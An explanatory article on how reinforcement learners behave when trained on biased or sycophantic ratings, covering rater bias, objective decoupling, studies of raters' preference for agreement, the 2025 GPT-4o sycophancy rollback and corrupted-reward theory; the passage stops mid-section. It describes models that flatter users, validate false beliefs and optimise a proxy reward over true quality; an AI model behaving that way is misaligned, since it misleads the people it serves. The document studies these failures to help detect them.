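# Learning true objectives from sycophantic or biased feedback in reinforcement learning

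## Ratings, true rewards and the bias toward pleasing answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, improves by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the action, called the reward, and shifts toward actions that score well. In a board game, the designer can compute the reward exactly. Much of what people want from AI systems, such as a good summary or good advice, has no formula for scoring it, so developers ask people or other AI models to rate the learner's actions and train on the ratings. Some raters reward an answer because it is pleasant or because everyone else liked it, rather than because it is right. Researchers study what a learner ends up doing when it trains on such biased ratings, and when it can still find out which actions are really good.

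Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic loop with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The learner starts by switching the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it settles on a policy (a rule that links each state to an action) that turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If the reward came instead from a tenant who prefers 78°F and presses a button when comfortable, the same procedure, working correctly, would learn to hold the room at 78°F.

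Much of the theory uses a simpler setting, the bandit problem, in which actions do not change the state of the world. The standard example is a gambler who pulls the arm of one slot machine each round and sees what it pays, but not what the other machines would have paid. In a contextual bandit, the learner also receives some information before each choice, such as a user's question.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measures a bandit learner by its regret, which is the total expected reward from always pulling the best arm minus the total expected reward from the arms the learner actually pulled. To calculate it, multiply how much worse each arm is than the best one by how often the learner pulled it, then add up the results. Regret is sublinear if the regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, so that pulls of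 clearly worse arms become rare. Standard algorithms achieve this. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB), for instance, adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms it has seldom tried, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made ratings central to language-model training, most famously with ChatGPT. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how much raters would like an answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually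 with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This resembles a contextual bandit because the prompt is the context, the whole answer is one action, and the model receives one score. The comparison fits long conversations and multi-step tasks less well.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's pretraining. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward correctness directly. Ratings matter most where no such check exists, and biased raters are also hardest to detect there.

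### What a rating contains

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, write every rating as a sum:

rating = true reward + rating bias + random noise

The true reward is how good the action is by the intended objective, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner does not see it directly. The noise, such as the effect of a misread line or a bad mood, varies from one rating to the next and averages out to zero. The rating bias is the error that stays the same each time the same rater judges the same action in the same context. It can be positive or negative, and it can depend on the subject. For example, a rater might score arithmetic answers accurately but score political answers by whether they agree with them.

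Collecting more ratings reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose noise typically moves a rating by 0.3, and a rater overrates some action by 0.2. The error from noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so it is about 0.03 after 100 ratings and 0.003 after 10,000. The average still converges to a value that is 0.2 too high, and a confidence interval computed from those ratings narrows around the wrong number. Hiring more raters helps only to the extent that their biases cancel.

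The distinction between noise and bias matters when choosing between human and AI raters. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI-generated preference data is the reverse. By his figures, a single human preference costs a dollar or more as of 2026, and an AI one costs less than a cent. A developer can therefore buy enough AI ratings to make the noise negligible, but buying more won't remove the bias. Calling human data "low-bias" seems generous, though, since Lambert's own list of its known problems includes a preference for long answers, certain formatting, and agreement with the rater's stated beliefs.

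The sum also assumes that a true reward exists. That is reasonable for a medical fact or a bridge calculation. But two raters may disagree about the tone of a condolence letter without either being wrong, and calling one of them biased presupposes that someone has already decided what the objective is.

### Kinds of biased rater

A sycophantic rater scores by what pleases the learner, a user or the group. Ghasemi and Crowley formalize this as a bias that follows the prevailing consensus instead of the true reward. They distinguish it from incompetence, where the bias is large only on subjects the rater does not understand.

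A lazy rater may save effort by giving everything the same score, or by scoring on something quick to see, such as length. Employers would normally catch this by comparing some of the work with known answers, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data has no correct label for each item, and that annotators disagree with each other anyway. A careless rating can therefore look identical to an unusual but sincere one.

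An adversarial rater gives scores intended to produce a particular outcome, but doesn't necessarily want to do damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences so that the trained system will suit them. For one published method of learning from raters with differing preferences, it proves that a single such rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The rater in the proof disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no rater, including this one, cares about.

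A rater's motive doesn't matter to a learner that just averages scores, because only the size and direction of the bias affect the average. Motive does matter when choosing a remedy. Better pay or closer supervision might improve a lazy rater's scores, while an adversarial rater may change tactics as soon as the learner stops using their scores.

Rating bias is a fault in the feedback a model learns from, so a sycophantic rater also differs from a sycophantic model. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, describe sycophancy in language models as agreeing with and flattering users, even when this makes their answers less correct. Raters who reward length will produce a model that is long-winded but doesn't flatter users. A sycophantic model can also be a sycophantic rater, when developers use it to rate another model's answers.

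Still, biased ratings can make a model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, but it did not measure how much the clicks alone contributed. Before launch, a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, judging partly by the same thumbs-up clicks, while some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users'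 response, and asking more users would not have helped.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains that, to a first approximation, training pushes a model toward endorsing its users' beliefs when answers that endorse them earn a higher learned reward, on average, than answers that do not. Biased human comparisons can create this gap. The effect depends on the difference in reward between the two kinds of answer, not on how generous the raters are overall.

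### Ten raters and two actions

In this example, a learner averages the scores of ten raters. Action A has a true reward of 0.9, and action B has a true reward of 0.2. Two raters honestly report these values, with some noise. The table shows how the averages change with the behavior of the other eight.

| What the other eight raters do | Mean for A | Mean for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score honestly | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
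| Add 0.1 to the honest score | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Give 1.0 to everything | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Give 0.5 to A and 1.0 to B | 0.58 | 0.84 | −0.26 |

Raters who add 0.1 to every rating are biased, but this bias doesn't matter because the learner only needs to identify the better action. Adding the same amount to both actions' ratings leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Constant praise does harm because a score of 1.0 overrates A by only 0.1 but B by 0.8. A still scores higher, but its lead falls from 0.70 to 0.14. Chen and colleagues show that the number of pulls a learner needs to rule out an inferior arm grows with the inverse square of the gap. Here the gap is one-fifth as large, so the learner needs about 25 times as many samples. Each pull of B still loses the full 0.70 in true reward, so true regret also rises about 25-fold, while regret computed from the ratings rises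 only about fivefold.

The factor of 25 assumes that the averaged rating is as noisy as before. If the eight raters give the same rating every time, they add no noise, and the factor falls to 5, the same as if the learner had two honest raters instead of ten.

Constant praise cannot change which action ranks first. With 99 praisers and one honest rater, A would still lead by 0.007, and a learner with enough ratings would detect it. The ranking flips only when the biased raters favor the worse action. If two of ten raters prefer A by 0.70, the other eight need to prefer B by just over 0.175 to outvote them. In the table's last row, those eight prefer B by 0.5, so B ranks first.

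In general, A's lead in the ratings equals its true lead plus the average bias toward A minus the average bias toward B. Bias misleads only where it differs between actions, and it reverses the ranking only when that difference favors the worse action by more than the true lead. The bounded scale and the plain average limit the damage a lone saboteur can do. If one rater in ten scores A at 0 and B at 1 while the other nine are honest, A's lead is still 0.53. A method that lets raters express unlimited strength of feeling removes this limit.

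### Objective decoupling

When biased ratings put a worse action above the best one, a good learning algorithm increases the loss of true reward, because it finds the top-rated action efficiently and keeps choosing it. This follows from the definition of regret alone.

1. Call the action with the highest mean rating S, and suppose that some other action is truly better than S by an amount Δ. In the last row of the table S is action B, and Δ is 0.70.
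2. Compute regret from the ratings, as if they were the truth. Every time the learner picks something other than S, this regret rises by at least d, the distance in mean rating between S and the runner-up. In the example d is 0.26.
3. Suppose the learner has sublinear regret on the ratings: after T rounds its expected total is at most g(T), and g(T)/T shrinks to zero. Since every departure from S costs at least d, the expected number of departures is at most g(T)/d.
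4. The learner has therefore picked S at least T − g(T)/d times on average. Each of those picks loses Δ in true reward, and no pick of any action can lose less than nothing. The expected true regret is at least Δ × (T − g(T)/d).
5. Divide by T. The term with g(T) vanishes as the rounds go on, so in the long run the learner loses at least Δ per round, for good. True regret grows in proportion to time.

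Ghasemi and Crowley use the term "objective decoupling" for this separation between what the learner pursues and what its designers wanted. A bound that Chen and colleagues prove for UCB shows how complete it can be. With the gap of 0.26, noise of standard deviation 1 in the averaged rating and their confidence parameter at 0.1, the algorithm picks the better action, A, at most about 3,000 times on average in 100,000 rounds. Its true regret is at least 67,900, whereas ignoring the raters and tossing a coin each round would give a regret of about 35,000. Over a million rounds, the upper bound on picks of A rises only to about 3,500.

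The result resembles what Lambert and others call over-optimization, where a model's score from its reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its answers peaks and then declines. In RLHF, part of the problem can come from a reward model that fits the raters' preferences imperfectly. The bandit case is starker because the learner estimates the average rating very accurately, and that accuracy leads it to choose worse actions.

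When the top-rated action really is the best one, the same steps show that true regret is sublinear too. The learner still chooses other actions at most g(T)/d times, and each such choice adds at most 1 to true regret on a scale from 0 to 1. This result covers the learner with eight raters who always praise, although it learns slowly. For a learner that follows the average rating, long-run success therefore depends on whether the best action has the highest average, and the amount of bias matters only insofar as it affects which action that is.

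Bias may also be limited to certain contexts. The argument then applies within each affected context, and the total loss grows with how often those contexts come up. Ghasemi and Crowley stress that the learner can then look well calibrated on average while failing on the questions where biased raters dominate.

The proof covers only learners that maximize the mean rating, and averaging hides the differences between raters. In the flipped example, the learner receives ten separate scores each round, two of which are right. A learner that weighted the raters separately and gave those two most of the weight would choose A, but it would need a way to identify them.

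## Measuring whether raters prefer agreement to accuracy

A developer can find out whether a pool of raters rewards agreement by studying choices the raters have already made or by giving them new choices with known answers. Testing the trained model isn't enough, because a model can become sycophantic for other reasons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier training is another cause. They therefore studied the raters as well.

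### Early evidence

Sharma and colleagues began with HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being picked when the other features are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

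Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features of raters' preferences, although no feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Because users are often right, answers that match their beliefs are often correct, and the regression can separate agreement from accuracy only as well as GPT-4 could judge accuracy.

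A second experiment used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. A language model wrote persuasive answers that agreed with each misconception, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers higher than a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, but the denials were also shorter and less polished. Truthful answers that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic ones, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

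Five crowdworkers then judged each pair of explained answers without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the false belief, so the agreeable answer did not flatter them. They probably made mistakes more because they were persuaded than because they liked agreement, and letting them check facts might have helped.

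The 45% figure may also be somewhat too high. The researchers ranked difficulty by Claude 2's estimate of how likely each misconception was to be true, and they acknowledged that some of the statements might be true. Those statements would tend to be in the hardest group, and choosing the "sycophantic" answer for them would be correct.

### When the answer is about the rater

People have more reason to favor agreement when an answer concerns their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which Reddit users had judged their side to be wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot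 set up to either affirm or criticize their behavior.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, or roughly half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. In comparisons of chatbots, people were also about 13% more willing to return to the affirming one. Yet the affirming replies left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from this effect.

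The experiments had no neutral reply, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a reward for approval, a penalty for criticism, or both. In the third experiment, nobody established who was right in the participants' real conflicts, so the results show that people prefer approval, but not that they prefer it to an accurate judgment.

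### Newer measurements of preference data

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues looked for the same tendency in existing preference data. Across answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of preferred answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of rejected ones. Preferred answers were also more often indirect, hedging instead of giving clear guidance (58% against 54%). Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem. These counts do not separate deserved from undeserved reassurance.

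In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate agreement from accuracy. They used a language model to classify each user claim as valid, false, contested or impossible to verify. The model then scored how far each answer agreed with the claim, and flagged answers that agreed when they should have corrected or challenged the user. On a test set of 299 examples, its flags matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

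The table below uses their published counts and leaves out ties. The third column covers pairs in which one answer was more agreeable, and the last covers pairs in which only one answer wrongly agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chose the more agreeable answer | Chose the wrongly agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 59% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 59% | 55% |
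| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Across all pairs, preferred answers were at most 2.3 percentage points more likely than rejected ones to wrongly agree with the user, and raters often favored agreement when the user was right. Raters also tended to reject answers that wrongly contradicted the user, so they prefer agreeable answers partly because those answers are correct.

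That reading seems too reassuring. The overall gap is small largely because both answers had the same flag in at least 80% of pairs. When only one answer agreed wrongly, raters who cared mainly about accuracy should have chosen it much less than half the time, but none of the three groups did.

The rates may partly reflect other differences between the answers, since a wrongly agreeing answer may have been clearer or more detailed. The flags are also noisy, because when the researchers compared three grading models, any two gave the same verdict on 71 to 78% of answers. Random grading errors pull the rates toward 50%, so they could hide a real preference for accuracy, but they could not push a rate above 50% on their own.

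The results also varied a lot by subject. For false claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but fell slightly below it in Community Alignment. Different instructions and raters may explain these differences between datasets, but the questions and answers also differ. A developer can't safely assume that a bias estimate from someone else's raters applies to their own.

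### AI raters

AI raters can pick up the bias from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Copies of a small Llama model trained on the resulting ratings agreed wrongly on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on ratings from instructions that favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values as likely to produce sycophancy. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

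Telling an AI rater to avoid sycophancy may not stop it from preferring sycophantic answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Google's Gemma model as a rater and guided it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A reward formula fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also found sycophancy in recent reward models. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but did not fix sycophancy.

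Models also differ greatly in how often they wrongly agree with users when answering them directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages containing doubtful claims, and the rate of wrong agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A model that wrongly agrees with users may not favor such agreement when it rates another model's answers, but a developer who plans to use a model as a rater should test it with and without information about the user.

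### Why OpenAI's tests missed the GPT-4o problem

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April 2025 update, but none of its launch tests measured it. The update combined a new reward signal from users' clicks with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The company's tests on fixed sets of questions covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its trial with users tracked clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can improve when users enjoy flattery. The hands-on testers were not explicitly asked to check for sycophancy. Some worried about changes in the model's tone and style, and they may have been describing sycophancy.

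OpenAI had noticed problems with the model's behavior by the Sunday after the rollout, and it changed the system prompt that night before later withdrawing the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

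### A paired-answer test

A developer can test a pool of raters directly by changing what the user claims to believe while keeping the answers the same.

1. Choose questions whose answers experts have checked, at several levels of difficulty. An error in the answer key will look like rater bias.
2. Write one correct answer and one plausible false answer to each. Match their length, tone and confidence. This matters because Fein and colleagues found that the accuracy of reward models fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.
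3. Write three versions of each question. In one, the user gives no opinion. In the others, the user suggests either the correct or the false answer, for example with the wording that Sharma and colleagues used: "I think the answer is [X], but I'm really not sure".
4. Show each rater only one version of a given question, with the two answers in random order, and ask which is better. Mix the test questions into ordinary work so that raters don't treat them differently.
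5. Compare how often raters choose the false answer in each version.

The answers should not contain "you're right", because their text must stay identical across versions. Any change in the choice rates beyond chance must then come from the user's stated belief. The invented results below show how often three pools of raters might choose the false answer.

| Pool | User gives no opinion | User suggests the false answer | User suggests the correct answer |
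|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Poorly informed | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Drawn to agreement | 10% | 40% | 5% |

The poorly informed pool makes many mistakes, but the user's opinion doesn't affect them. Training or access to reference material could help. The third pool knows the answers about as well as the first, yet its error rate quadruples when the user is wrong. Testing it only on neutral questions would not reveal this increase.

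Even the third pool chooses the correct answer 60% of the time when the user suggests the false one. Raters might split 60 to 40 on every question, or nearly all of them might choose the false answer on 40% of the questions and the correct answer on the rest. In the second case, a learner that follows the majority will learn the wrong answer to that 40% of the questions, so the developer should also report results for each question.

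Raters may shift toward the user's belief because they want to please the user, or because they don't know the answer and reasonably treat the user's opinion as weak evidence. A fourth version can help separate these explanations by attributing the false belief to someone else, as in "A friend told me the answer is X". If raters shift only when the belief is the user's own, deference to the user is the more likely cause.

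The raters in the test should also have the same role as in real training. If users will rate answers to their own questions, the developer can first ask raters what they believe and then show them answers that support or contradict those beliefs. For AI raters, it helps to write several versions of each answer so that one unusual phrase doesn't determine the result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for instance, compared 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt to test reward models.

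Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection) takes about 290 independent judgments per version. Judgments by the same person are not fully independent. If each rater judged 20 questions, all in one version, and those judgments had a correlation of 0.1, the test would need about 840 judgments per version. Giving each rater a mix of versions avoids much of this increase, because a rater's general carelessness then affects all versions alike.

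### Why agreement among raters is not enough

Agreement among raters is less expensive to measure than accuracy, which requires checked answers, but it shows only that raters make similar choices. Suppose each rater independently picks the correct one of two answers 90% of the time. Two raters will make the same choice 82% of the time, since both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. If each rater instead picks the agreeable false answer 90% of the time, two raters will still agree 82% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, because the correction is the same in both cases. Honest but less skilled raters, each right 70% of the time, would agree on only 58% of questions and look worse than the biased raters.

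The same problem affects the usual check on a reward model, which measures how well the model predicts choices held back from training. If the same kind of raters made those choices, a reward model that has learned their bias will score better than one that has not.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could bias ratings, because raters under sustained stress may start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional reassurance. In one of their examples, 20% of ratings come from raters in this state, which raises their chance of choosing the reassuring answer by 15 percentage points and shifts the average across all ratings by 3 points.

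Shared conditions can also make a large pool of raters less informative than it looks. The standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' ratings. If, for example, each group has 200 raters and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of a choice rate near 50% rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. A 3-point shift would then be hard to distinguish from chance, but it would still enter the training data. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

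To look for signs of this bias, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed an audit that gives a model 200 prompts. Fifty concern trauma, 50 concern loneliness, 50 are neutral and 50 fall on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The audit measures features such as how early reassurance appears and how often the answer moves on to practical help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect a model shaped by stressed raters to give unusually strong reassurance on the distress prompts but not on the neutral ones. General training for warmth should increase reassurance on both.

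The September 2026 version of the paper describes a planned pilot study but has no results. The audit also examines models, not raters, so even a clear pattern could have another cause, such as a deliberate decision by the developer. A more direct test would follow individual raters and check whether their choices change as they see more distressing material. Only companies with access to individual raters' records could run it.

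### Questions with no right answer

The paired-answer test needs an answer that is definitely false. Questions about grief, taste or a family argument often don't have one. Raters may even be right to follow the user's view. For example, someone who says they prefer short poems should get a short poem.

A developer can still test whether raters are consistent. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 disputes from Reddit and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. They then asked 11 models whether the narrator was at fault. On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of disputes. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68% for the smallest Llama model. A developer could show raters the same pairs of stories and ask them to choose between an answer that clears the narrator and one that doesn't. Raters who regularly clear both sides are agreeing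 with the narrator regardless of who is right.

This test misses any bias that stays the same when the narrator changes, such as raters always siding with parents against their children. It can also indicate bias where there is none, because a retold story may leave out or soften the facts that made its narrator look guilty.

Results on factual questions may not carry over to personal ones. *ELEPHANT* found that GPT-4o was highly sycophantic on social questions and Gemini was the least sycophantic model, while an earlier study of agreement with users' explicit claims found the reverse. If raters vary in the same way, those who reward accurate answers about chemistry could still reward flattering advice about a marriage.

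## Deciding whether ratings alone can reveal the truth

The paired-answer test needs questions with checked answers. Learning from ratings alone is harder, because different truths can produce the same ratings. If raters prefer action A, then A may be better and the raters honest, or B may be better and the raters biased. When both cases would produce exactly the same ratings, the learner cannot tell them apart, however much data or computing power it has. Statisticians then say that the truth is not identifiable. Whether the truth is identifiable depends on what the developer can safely assume about the raters, so this question comes before the choice of algorithm.

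### Every world has a mirror image

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner with a single source of reward. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a learner moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. It adds a corruption function, which turns the true reward of a state into the reward the learner observes there. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The shower's true reward is low, but the robot observes the maximum. Like rating bias, this error is the same on every visit, so repeated visits don't reveal it.

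Their No Free Lunch theorem covers the case where rewards range from 0 to 1 and the developer rules out no true reward function or corruption function. Every learner's worst-case true regret is then at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which the true rewards are reversed but the observed rewards are the same.

1. Take any world, with true reward R(s) in each state s and corruption function C. The learner observes C(R(s)).
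2. Build a second world in which the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s). Its corruption function first subtracts the true reward from 1 and then applies C, so the learner again observes C(R(s)).
3. The learner sees the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a total true reward of G over t rounds in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M be the most, and m the least, true reward that any policy could collect in the original world. The best policy in the mirror world collects t − m. The learner's regret is therefore M − G in the original world and G − m in the mirror world.
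5. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes, but the cake reward might be the corrupt one and the shower reward genuine. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. Its practical use is to make developers state which kinds of corruption they are ruling out, and why.

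### Modeling the corruption may not help

A natural response is to build a learner that accounts for the ways its rewards may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues tested this idea under assumptions that favor the learner. The designers may have made some states safe from corruption, and at most q of the other states are corrupt. The learner can reach every state and stay in any of them. Good states are also common. For instance, at least half of the states outside the safe set have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

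Two idealized Bayesian learners start with a probability for each possible world and update those probabilities as they observe rewards. One maximizes the observed reward, while the other uses the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes the expected true reward. In the worst case, both do almost as badly as possible. With ten states outside the safe set, only two of them corrupt, either learner can lose 0.9 of true reward per round indefinitely.

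The failure of the more careful learner follows from another pair of worlds. After visiting every state, this learner settles in the one that looks best given its beliefs. Now consider a world with the same observed rewards in which that state truly has the lowest reward, while the worst-looking state truly has a reward of 1. Only those two states need to be corrupt. The learner makes the same observations, settles in the same state and never finds out. (The proof requires that the learner's initial beliefs favor one state over all others after exploration, as nearly all initial beliefs do.)

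This is a worst case, and a Bayesian learner might be right to give the bad world a tiny probability. But it would be relying on its initial beliefs, because the observed rewards are equally likely in both worlds and so never change the odds between them. A sophisticated statistical model of rater bias has the same limitation. When two explanations fit the ratings equally well, the odds between them remain whatever the developer assumed at the start.

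Everitt and colleagues found a way to limit the loss from corrupt rewards without learning the true ones. A quantilizing learner explores every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward above some threshold, and stays there. If corrupt states are rare and good states are common, it will probably pick a good one. Under the same assumptions as before, with n states in total, the long-run loss is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))² per round. This bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.19 if 1% are.

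With two actions, one of which may be corrupt, the bound is 0.91, which is almost useless. The method suits tasks such as writing, where many different answers are acceptable, provided that raters overrate only a few of them. Raters who like flattery overrate every flattering answer, and those answers could easily fill the top of the ranking.

### Judging a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can observe the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues also studied "decoupled" feedback, which lets the learner get information about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Corruption then depends on where the robot receives the information, and information received in a corrupt state may be wrong about any state.

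Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, and the learner is given this information.

| Feedback | Rewards observed from state 1 | Rewards observed from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state judged from both | State 1: 0, state 2: 1 | State 1: 0, state 2: 1 | (0, 1) |
| Each state judged only from itself | State 1: 0 | State 2: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

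With decoupled feedback, both states give the same report. If the report were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, but the learner is given that at most one is. The true rewards must therefore be 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. The ordinary learner can rule out only the case where state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 0, since that would require two errors.

The ordinary learner can still act optimally by staying in state 2, which is at least as good as state 1 in all three remaining cases. A learner may be able to find a best action without finding the true reward, which makes some of the rating problems below easier than they look.

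The general theorem says that a learner can find the true reward of every state if it can judge each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt. The proof uses a majority vote. Among 2q + 1 reports, at most q can be wrong, so at least q + 1 are right, and all the right ones agree. The two-state example does not meet this condition, because with q = 1 the theorem requires reports from three states. Two were enough only because their reports agreed. If state 1 had reported (0, 1) and state 2 had reported (1, 0), the learner could not have known which to believe.

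Under the theorem's conditions, the Bayesian learner that maximizes true reward also achieves sublinear true regret, so its failure in the earlier setting came from a lack of information.

The same rule can be applied to a pool of raters instead of places. With ten raters, a majority vote finds the true reward if the developer averages out their noise and can guarantee that at most four are biased on any question. A guarantee of at most five is not enough. But Everitt and colleagues warn that their assumption suits broken sensors better than human error. A person who is wrong about showers will give the same wrong answer in the kitchen, the hall and the garden, so asking that person from more places adds no information.

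Watching what people do can fail in the same way as asking them. Everitt and colleagues describe a learner that infers a person's goals from their actions but may misperceive those actions in one state. The person leaves that state half the time. They may be trying to leave and succeeding only half the time, while the learner misreads their attempts, or they may be trying to stay and succeeding only half the time, while the learner reads them correctly. Both explanations predict the same observations. A learner that treats misperception as unlikely will infer that the person wants to stay, and if that is wrong, it will incur the maximum regret.

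### An impossibility theorem for raters

The decoupling result in Ghasemi and Crowley's *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies only to learners that follow the average rating. A learner that uses the separate ratings more cleverly might still find the true objective.

In their paper on contextual bandits, Ghasemi and Crowley extend the claim to every algorithm that uses ratings alone. Suppose that in some share μ of contexts, fewer than half of the raters are honest and the better of two actions beats the other by Δ. They prove that two worlds exist in which the ratings have the same probability distribution but the best actions differ. Over T rounds, any algorithm that never checks an answer must lose at least ¼ × Δ × μ × T in one of these worlds. This bound also applies to medians, trimmed means and other robust averages, since they use only the ratings.

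The printed proof does not establish the theorem, because its two worlds produce different ratings. For example, action A might have a true reward of 0.9 and B of 0.2 in world 0, with the values swapped in world 1. Two of ten raters are honest. In the proof, the other eight give the true rewards of world 1 as their scores in both worlds, so here they always rate A 0.2 and B 0.9.

So all ten raters agree in world 1, while in world 0 the two honest raters contradict the other eight. The average score for A is 0.20 in world 1 and 0.34 in world 0, so a learner with enough ratings will be able to distinguish the two worlds. It could follow the raters when they all agree and the minority when they split. This rule picks the right action in both worlds without checking any answers.

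According to the proof, exchanging the two sets of scores leaves the overall mixture unchanged. But the liars' scores are fixed, so no exchange takes place. Even if the liars did reverse their scores, the mixture would change from two raters for A and eight for B to eight for A and two for B. It would stay the same only if the two groups were the same size.

### Repairing the proof

Two equal blocs are enough to repair it when everyone else gives uninformative praise, as with two blocs of two raters each and six other raters who give only that praise.

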